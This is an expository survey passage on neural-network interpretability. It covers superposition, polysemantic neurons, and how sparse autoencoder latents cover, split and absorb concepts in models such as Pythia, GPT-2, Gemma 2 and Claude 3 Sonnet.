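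A single neuron can compute the AND of two features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. If each pair has its own neuron, every neuron is monosemantic, but the layer needs n(n − 1)/2 neurons for n features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its features are on. To read the AND of "French" and "law", they average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

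Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each possible connection exists with a probability of 5%. About 25 neurons are then connected to both "French" and "law", and all of them fire for a French statute. For a French cookbook, "French" and "cooking" are on but "law" is off, so only those of the 25 neurons that are also connected to "cooking" fire. That is 5% of them on average, so the readout is about 0.05 instead of 0. The layer's 10,000 neurons make almost 500,000 ANDs available, and no neuron represents any single AND.

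Unlucky connections could make the error much larger for some pairs. The proof therefore chooses the connection probability so that the error stays below a limit ε for every pair and every allowed input. The required number of neurons depends on how the features arrive:

| Task | Neurons needed, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| All pairs, with a separate input dimension for each feature | 1/ε² |
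| All pairs, with the input features already in superposition | √n/ε² |
| A circuit of many layers, with n features per layer and at most s of them on | n^(2/3)s² |

In the last case, small errors would grow from layer to layer, so the construction alternates layers that compute with layers that correct the errors. Small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, often have little effect on its output, which is weak evidence that real models also correct errors.

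The results require that each feature is either on or off, that only a limited number are on at once, and that a linear readout recovers each input feature with a small error on every input. A threshold that separates inputs with the feature from those without it is not enough, because the margin can be so small that no MLP layer makes the AND of two such features separable.

The results also describe growth for very large n and may not apply at realistic sizes. The first row of the table omits a factor of log⁸n, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts at about 25 billion for a million features. With this factor included and ε set to 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, while using one neuron for each pair of features would take only 500 billion. This is not a precise estimate because the formula also omits a constant factor, but the saving may appear only at sizes that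 no model has.

### Whether training finds such circuits

Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable too. For each pair of features, the readout adds the activations of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the others. When both features are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so those neurons are more active on average than the others.

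*Compressed Computation* (2025) found something similar in a toy network trained to compute ANDs. Freezing the first layer at random values and training only the rest produced a similar pattern of readouts. Replacing the random weights with the cleaner binary weights of the trained circuit improved the loss only by a constant factor.

An AND of two concepts can therefore be readable from a layer even though training did not put it there. If a researcher trains a classifier on a model's activations and it detects "French law", the model itself may not use that combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why researchers had been able to read arbitrary logical combinations of concepts from language models.

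A later result by Adler and Shavit, which the survey describes, limits how much a network can compute in superposition. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any list of K ANDs, with the weights set to suit the list. Specifying the list takes about K log K bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and m neurons per layer has on the order of m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, K can't be much larger than m²/log m. By contrast, the number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with m. The limit is consistent with the earlier construction, which always computes the same complete set of pairs and so needs no bits to specify a list.

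Other experiments tested whether training leads to this kind of sharing. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. The network's loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and Braun and colleagues took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the network's design had added a linear mixture of the features to the correct outputs. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

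Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without the mixture. With squared error as the loss, it handled half of the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it spread its errors evenly over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested, but the outputs were only about 81% of the correct values.

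The choice of loss matters because the fourth power weights large errors more heavily. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5 under squared error, but as much as sixteen under the fourth power. The fourth power therefore favors spreading the error over many features rather than dropping some of them. The absolute-value network shared neurons even under squared error, so the task and the architecture matter too. Language models are trained on another loss, and these experiments don't show which solution it favors.

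### Sharing by accident

Features can also share a neuron when there are more than enough neurons for each to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Because the weights are random at the start of training, one neuron may happen to respond more strongly than any other to both "dogs" and "airplanes". If training strengthens whichever neuron is ahead for each concept, this neuron can end up representing both.

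*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier post about the work, derives how often this should happen in a toy model with n features and at least n neurons. The model resembles the first toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but its loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute activations. Each training example contains exactly one feature.

Training pushes each weight of feature i up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight toward zero with the same force. A weight grows only if its absolute value is above

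λ / (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

As the length of the feature's vector approaches one, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start, so a single neuron represents the feature.

The probability that two features start with their largest weight on the same neuron is 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so we expect about n²/2m collisions. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and one or both have to give up the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite and the ReLU on the output removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

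n² / 4m

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results fitted the formula. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and four in the widest, which has 16 neurons per feature. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons.

The model differs from language models in three ways. Language models are not normally trained with a penalty on activations, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. Collisions are harmless in the model partly because no two features ever occur together. One of the researchers agreed with a reader that the result depends on this, but replied that most unrelated features in real data rarely occur together either. The model's hidden layer also has no ReLU, so one neuron can represent two features with positive and negative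 values. In an MLP layer, the features would have to avoid interference in some other way, for example by never appearing in the same context.

Adding neurons could show whether features share a neuron by accident or because there are too few neurons. Sharing caused by a shortage should disappear once there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, while accidental sharing should fall only as 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. The result would be easy to interpret in a toy model, but a wider language model may also learn more features, so the shortage could persist.

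Retraining the network from different random weights can also help show whether concepts share a neuron by accident. If the same concepts share a neuron in run after run, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an accident would usually group different concepts each time. Different groupings are harder to interpret, because chance also decided most of the arrangement in the previous section's toy networks when there wasn't enough space for independent features.

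The most direct evidence that the two concepts didn't need to share a neuron would be an idle neuron that one of them could move to without raising the loss. The post proposes a repair based on a similar idea: copy the polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one of the concepts. The post leaves open whether anyone can identify the cause from a finished model alone.

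### How sharing develops during training

In the accidental case, the starting weights largely decide which features will share a neuron, though features that compete for space can change places later. Elhage and colleagues tracked the training of a toy network without hidden neurons, whose features all ended up in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The fraction of a dimension that each feature occupied jumped between a few values, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly when this happened. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many such small jumps.

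Elhage and colleagues also followed the training of the network from the previous section that arranged two correlated sets of features as an octahedron. The network first learned a linear solution similar to principal component analysis, then rearranged the features in distinct steps, each visible in the loss. This suggests that models may at first represent related features together and separate them only later, though Elhage and colleagues think their training results are among the least likely to apply to real models.

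*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues tracked in 2025 how polysemanticity emerges in language models during training. The paper warns that all such measurements share a problem: the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic may contain the same word. A neuron that fires for "bank" both in texts about rivers and in texts about money may seem to represent two concepts when it only detects the word. Measured changes in polysemanticity over training could therefore partly reflect when a model learns to recognize words.

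### Which concepts have their own neurons in language models

The main study of this question by type of concept is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the information about the feature, but if the probe needs several neurons, the feature may be spread over them.

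One test used 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many neurons fired for a compound but not for other pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations in the same early layer separated it almost perfectly from everything else. Each of the three also responded to many other things, which were different for each neuron.

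Gurnee and colleagues argue that phrases are well suited to this kind of sharing. There are far too many for each to have its own neuron, and only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token, so phrases of the same length never interfere by occurring together. In a simple model of phrase detection in superposition, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them inactive unless several inputs are active together. When the researchers examined the weights of every layer in seven models, they found this pattern much more strongly in the early layers of all seven than in the later ones.

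For concepts that describe a whole passage, by contrast, the researchers found context neurons in the middle layers that fired almost only in French text, in code written in the programming language Go, or in US patent documents. The word "return" exists in many programming languages, but one neuron fired on it only in Go code. Setting a context neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text in that context and had almost no effect elsewhere.

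The researchers suggest that such concepts are important enough to justify a whole neuron and are also harder to put in superposition. The first reason agrees with the toy models, in which more important features were more likely to get their own neuron. Superposition is harder for a feature like "this text is French" because it is active on nearly every token of a French passage, along with the features for whatever the passage is about. If it shared a neuron with one of those features, the two would interfere repeatedly.

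The evidence that these neurons are monosemantic is weaker than the evidence that the others are polysemantic. One unrelated phrase that activates a neuron shows that it has a second meaning, but nobody can check billions of tokens to prove that it has none. Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly on their test data. In a larger sample, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Looking only at the strongest activations can also make a polysemantic neuron seem monosemantic. For one such neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the top 20 examples from ten billion tokens came from German words that begin with "Schönhe".

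A probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove superposition either. A model could recognize athletes with one neuron for each sport, and a probe for "athlete" would then need all of them. Only one of those neurons would fire for a given athlete, whereas the three neurons for "social security" fire together. But neurons firing together doesn't prove superposition, because separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer" would also fire together for a living female soccer player.

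The effect of model size varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people tended to need fewer neurons as models grew, while compound words and parts of speech changed little. Some features seemed to split in larger models. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, and a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. Setting one context neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, which suggests that the larger model also represents French in other ways.

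All seven models belong to one family and are small by current standards. Neuron audits from 2026 also conflict with claims about how polysemantic most neurons are. The contrast between phrases and contexts fits the theory well, but the study didn't vary frequency, importance and co-occurrence separately, so it can't show which of them is responsible.

### Training polysemanticity away

Superposition is easy to remove from toy models. Elhage and colleagues did so by adding a penalty on the hidden activations, which in effect drops the features below a certain importance, especially those that don't line up with a neuron, and so raises the loss. They expected the increase to be large in language models, which encode information about many very rare things, such as people with only a modest public presence.

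If training has found the amount of superposition with the lowest loss, reducing it slightly should barely raise the loss. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs, since interference makes a network more vulnerable to such changes. This reduced superposition too, but removing it completely required changes 80% as large as the inputs.

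Gurnee and colleagues discussed softmax linear units, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, and thought that efforts to remove superposition probably either hide it or make the model uncompetitive. The 2023 one-layer study also showed that neurons can remain polysemantic even after superposition is gone.

Another approach is to add neurons without adding much computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons form blocks called experts, and only a few blocks run on each token. The model can therefore have many times more neurons for about the same amount of computation, so fewer features need to share a neuron. Elhage and colleagues expected these models to have less superposition, but they based this on theory and preliminary calculations and didn't train one.

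How much computation this saves depends on whether features fall into blocks that are rarely needed together. Neurons for German don't have to run on French text, and neurons for Harry Potter don't have to run on scientific papers. But a German translation of Harry Potter needs both, so the model has to run both experts or duplicate some features across them.

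## How often a concept must occur to get its own latent

Training polysemanticity out of a language model has significant drawbacks, so researchers usually look for its features with sparse autoencoders instead. So far, these autoencoders have had far fewer latents than the number of concepts a large model seems to represent, so only some concepts get their own latent. Whether a concept gets one depends heavily on how often it occurs in text.

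### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. To find out whether an SAE had a latent for a particular concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of the explanation. An explanation that named Feynman only as one example of a mid-century physicist would have failed.

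The researchers applied this test to chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. All had single-word names with few other common meanings, and their frequencies varied widely. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This method overcounts a few elements, such as lead.

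Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to get a latent was similar in all four categories. A dictionary was more than 50% likely to include a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens.

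| Latents | Dead | Live | Even chance of a latent at slightly less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

If the rule continues to hold, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest dictionary had only 12 million live latents. That count is also uncertain. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of the "dead" latents may have represented rare concepts that were absent from the sample.

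### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain the order with a simple model of SAE training. Suppose each feature is either present at full strength or absent, and each latent serves only one feature. Without a latent for a feature, the SAE makes an error of 1 whenever the feature occurs. With one, it makes no error but pays the sparsity penalty λ. A latent for a feature with frequency p therefore lowers the average loss by

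p(1 − λ)

and an SAE with N latents does best by giving them to the N most common features. The model leaves out overlap between features, which its authors accept as a simplification.

A standard SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so its loss gives no extra weight to a rare concept that strongly affects the model's predictions. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, a model could represent a rare feature if the loss weighted errors in that feature heavily.

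Templeton and colleagues suggest that their rule may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the r-th most common item is proportional to 1/r. If a model has a billion concepts and the r-th most common occurs on one token in r, the millionth occurs once in a million tokens. A dictionary that covers the million most common concepts therefore has a threshold of one in a million tokens.

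| Live latents | Rarest concept with a latent | Share of concepts covered | Share of all occurrences covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | once in 1 million tokens | 0.1% | 68% |
| 12 million | once in 12 million tokens | 1.2% | 79% |
| 100 million | once in 100 million tokens | 10% | 89% |
| 1 billion | once in 1 billion tokens | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in dictionary size adds only about 11 percentage points to the last column. A small dictionary can therefore describe most of what happens on a typical token and still lack latents for nearly all concepts.

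The computation needed to train an SAE grows faster than its number of latents. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues assume, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Computation is proportional to latents times training steps, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion, about 83 times as many, would take about 83 times as much data and 7,000 times as much computation. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and they expected that finding a full set for all layers with their methods would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

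Real frequencies may not follow Zipf's law this closely. Michaud and colleagues examined two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, frequency fell with rank r as 1/r^0.74 in one SAE and 1/r^0.57 in the other. If concept frequencies followed the first curve even for rare concepts, an SAE would need 22 times as many latents to capture a concept ten times rarer, instead of the ten times as many that Zipf's law implies. But the measured frequencies are those of latents, which don't correspond to concepts one to one.

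### What a missing latent means

A concept without its own latent may still be cleanly represented in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. Most of the others are probably missing from the dictionary rather than from the model. However, the model could assemble the list outside the middle layer, so its answer doesn't prove that each borough has a direction there.

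The information can also be present in the SAE's output without a dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, which together identify New York City. The concept may also lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which accounted for up to 35% of the variance in the three dictionaries. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) calls this part dark matter.

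Frequency could matter at two stages. A model may never form a feature for an element that is rare in its training data, and an SAE may never form a latent for a feature that is rarely active during the SAE's training. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they trained their SAEs on text very similar to the model's training data. Training a second SAE on the same unchanged model, using text that mentions rare elements far more often, could separate them. If latents for those elements appeared, the information must already have been in the model.

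An example from image models points to the second stage. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for latents that matched labeled features of birds. The best match for "purple underparts" retrieved four pictures, none of which showed a bird with that feature. The paper's explanation is that the SAE was trained on too few such birds to learn a latent for them.

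### How latents split

In a larger dictionary, many of the additional latents represent finer versions of concepts that a smaller dictionary already had, rather than new concepts. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting. In their one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

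One of the three latents fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. This split reflects a difference in what the model predicts next. The tokenizer joins neighboring digits into a single token, so one digit token never follows another, and the digit latent gave much less weight to digits as the next token. The researchers could not explain the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. It fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

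Latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries split in the same way. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes that were unlike any nearby latent in the smallest, so larger dictionaries both split existing latents and add new ones. Common contexts can take up many latents before a rare element gets its first. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

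Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an SAE would find if its dictionary were large enough. They suggested that similar true features lie close together, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent. However, they noted that latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so the latents do not form a simple branching tree.

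Splitting might also continue without revealing new features. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, a shape that language models use to represent the days of the week. The SAEs could lower their loss slightly by covering the circle with dozens of latents, each firing on a shorter arc. In a simulation where the most common feature behaved like this and all the others needed one latent each, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

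Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs have this problem. When they also let the points vary in distance from the center, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs gained little from having more than about two latents per dimension. Few latents in Gemma Scope had a near-duplicate, which is also evidence against heavy tiling. The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries doesn't show whether the problem occurs there, because in the formulas of Michaud and colleagues, a threshold of roughly one divided by the number of latents can result either from Zipf's law or from latents piling up on common features.

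### Whether any dictionary has the true units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that no dictionary size yields the true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their main evidence comes from eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

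Researchers tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by adding latents from a larger one. If a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Adding latents above 0.7 usually made the reconstruction worse because the SAE then counted the same information twice, so these latents had to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and when it was active, the smaller SAE's errors grew about twice as much as the larger one's.

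This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, which we would expect even if models had a true set of features. The argument about atomicity is a stronger objection to that view. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each color and shape, activates two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the larger dictionary, even though it contains no new information.

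Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each vector. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled latents from a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, as expected if large dictionaries combine concepts that small ones represent separately.

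However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the rest of the Einstein vector could contain something specific to Einstein. We would also expect a separate Einstein feature to overlap with "scientist" and "Germany", because concepts from the same contexts often have similar directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the reported tests do not settle how latents relate to the model's own units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

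It is also doubtful that the set of latents an SAE learns is unique, because two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different latents. The amount of overlap varies widely. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that in GPT-2, latents that recur across runs are more common in later layers.

### The recovery principle

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, defends the idea of true features, which it calls atoms. The theory assumes the linear representation hypothesis, with M atoms in total and at most K active on any input, and that the activation vector determines which atoms are present and how strongly. If the atoms occur in every combination and their strengths vary freely, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K active units. A dictionary with fewer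 than M units must sometimes use at least 2K active units.

The paper illustrates this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for both, "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree on its own and needs two words to describe it, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

This result seems to conflict with the blue square example, where the larger dictionary needs only one latent, but the two make different assumptions about strengths. One latent is enough for a blue square if colors and shapes are either present or absent, but it can't record both strengths if "blue" can be faint while "square" is strong. Whether language models are closer to the first case or the second is an empirical question.

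No real SAE is large enough to hold every atom, so the paper's more useful result concerns dictionaries that are too small. Its recovery principle states that an SAE with m latents, a suitable number of which are active, recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the atom's frequency, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. Two atoms that always occur together are an exception, since nothing in the data distinguishes them. A second theorem extends the principle to parent and child concepts, such as "pet" and "dog".

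The guarantee is weak. In the Zipf example with a billion concepts and a million latents, the remaining concepts have a combined frequency of 6.9 per token, more than any single concept can have, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If frequencies fall as 1/r^1.5, the number of guaranteed atoms is proportional to the cube root of m, and the cube root of 131,072 is only 51. SAEs recovered far more atoms than this in the researchers' simulations, so the principle may hold in more cases than the proof covers.

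### Tests on embedding models

If the recovery principle holds, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and large enough dictionaries should contain both broad concepts and their subdivisions. The researchers tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for use in search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts and counted two latents as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

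In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for one embedding model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while principal component directions matched at most 15% of the time and usually about 1%.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but two latents can reach it without representing exactly the same thing. One of the paper's examples, a latent that combines 0.84 of the direction for words beginning with "ap" and 0.34 of the direction for words beginning with "a", would count as a match for a pure "ap" latent.

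The researchers tested the third prediction on first letters and two-letter beginnings of words, cities with their countries and continents, and the biological classification of species. At every level, the single latent that best identified the category came from one of the two largest dictionaries. Size alone may explain some of this, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates. In the study of bird images, even untrained SAEs matched labels better as they grew from 128 to 4,096 latents.

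Broad latents sometimes disappeared and then came back. The table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on words with each of four beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words, a pattern known as absorption. According to the paper, an SAE with too few latents for a family of concepts mixes the parent into each child, and separates them once it has enough. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture allows for ever finer latents, but it doesn't predict that the broad ones return.

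The dip also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per text as the largest. Splitting may therefore depend more on how many latents can be active than on how many exist. The paper suggests that the sparsity penalty in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries was too strong and the latents for San Francisco landmarks are mixtures that share a component for the region.

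This could also explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold, but the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. The atomic-features study raised that number from 32 to 128 as its dictionaries grew. The Einstein latent might split into several latents in a large dictionary that allowed more of them to be active, but nobody has run that comparison on the same model.

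Allowing more active latents doesn't always make them more consistent between runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with k = 256 had almost no latents in common across random starting weights, unlike those with k = 64 or 128. More of their latents were dead (69%, compared with at most 1.4%), but this didn't account for the difference. In the atomic-features study, agreement between two runs also fell as dictionaries grew, from 87% of latents at a size of 4,096 to 54% at 32,768. These mismatches could come from rare atoms that neither dictionary has room to recover reliably, so the theory is hard to refute with dictionaries of this size.

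Results for vectors that summarize a whole text may not apply to a language model's residual stream, where the number and mixture of active features could differ. The researchers suggest testing residual streams next.

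## Entanglement that the sparse autoencoder itself creates

A latent can mix two concepts even if the model represents them in completely separate directions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term of an SAE's loss is directly connected to the model. The sparsity term rewards descriptions that use few active latents, and the shortest description may not match the model's own features. One consequence is absorption, which is why the latent for words beginning with "a" stopped firing on most words beginning with "ab".

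### Why the parent latent stops firing

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with a direction a and the word "short" with a direction b, where a and b are perpendicular and have length one. "Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, because the child never occurs without the parent. Together, the two features add a + b to the activations on "short" and only a on other words that begin with S.

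An SAE with one latent for each concept can reconstruct "short" in two ways:

| Dictionary | Decoder vector of the "short" latent | Latents active on "short" | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | b | Both | a + b |
| Absorbed | a + b | Only the "short" latent | a + b |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses one active latent instead of two. For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must stay off when the word is "short". An encoder vector of a − b keeps it off, because its dot product is 1 with a and 0 with a + b.

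Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that training favors the second solution. They considered every intermediate case, with encoder vector a − δb for the parent latent and decoder vector b + δa for the child latent, where δ runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbed). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If q is the frequency of tokens with both features and r the frequency of tokens with only the parent, the average penalty is

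λ[q(2 − δ) + r]

This falls steadily as δ rises. With q = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the part in brackets drops from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof's penalty ignores the length of the decoder vectors. If the penalty includes the length, as in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, the part in brackets drops only to 0.27 because the vector a + b is longer, but absorption still has the lower loss.

The researchers confirmed this with an SAE trained on four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the latents for the other two features were unaffected.

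Absorption is often partial. If the parent's strength varies, a single latent for a + b can't represent that variation, so the parent latent sometimes fires weakly as a correction. In one experiment, its activation was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.22 when the child was present too. When the parent was a little weaker than usual, at 0.75, the latent switched off completely. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

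Absorption is also a problem in SAEs without a sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents on each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k per input across a batch. When absorption makes one active latent unnecessary, the SAE can use another in its place to represent a different feature, which lowers the reconstruction error.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study the opposite outcome, in which one broad latent replaces several narrow ones. Suppose k kinds of fruit are active at once, and each adds a component of length α to a direction they all share. If every active latent costs λ, one latent for each fruit costs kλ and leaves no error. A single "fruit" latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The single latent is therefore cheaper when

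λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With two fruits and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.5. In all 30 artificial settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, the change happened within 15% of the predicted value.

### The words that a "starts with S" latent misses

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They had the model identify the first letters of words because the correct answer is always known. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, then gave a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the new word, then found the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe.

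None of the SAEs had first-letter latents that classified words as well as the probes did. Latents from very sparse SAEs were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Those from less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but fired more often on words that didn't start with the letter.

In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 looked like a good "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe detected the first letter and the model could name it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

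To check whether this affected the model's output, the researchers switched off the latents one at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was using the "starts with S" direction on "short", but the SAE had encoded that direction in latent 1085 rather than in its "starts with S" latent.

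To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues counted words that met three conditions:

- The probe identified the first letter, but none of the main latents for that letter fired.
- Switching off one particular latent hurt the model's answer much more than switching off any other.
- That latent's direction overlapped with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger or sparser SAEs. In a later comparison, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 40 of them active on average.

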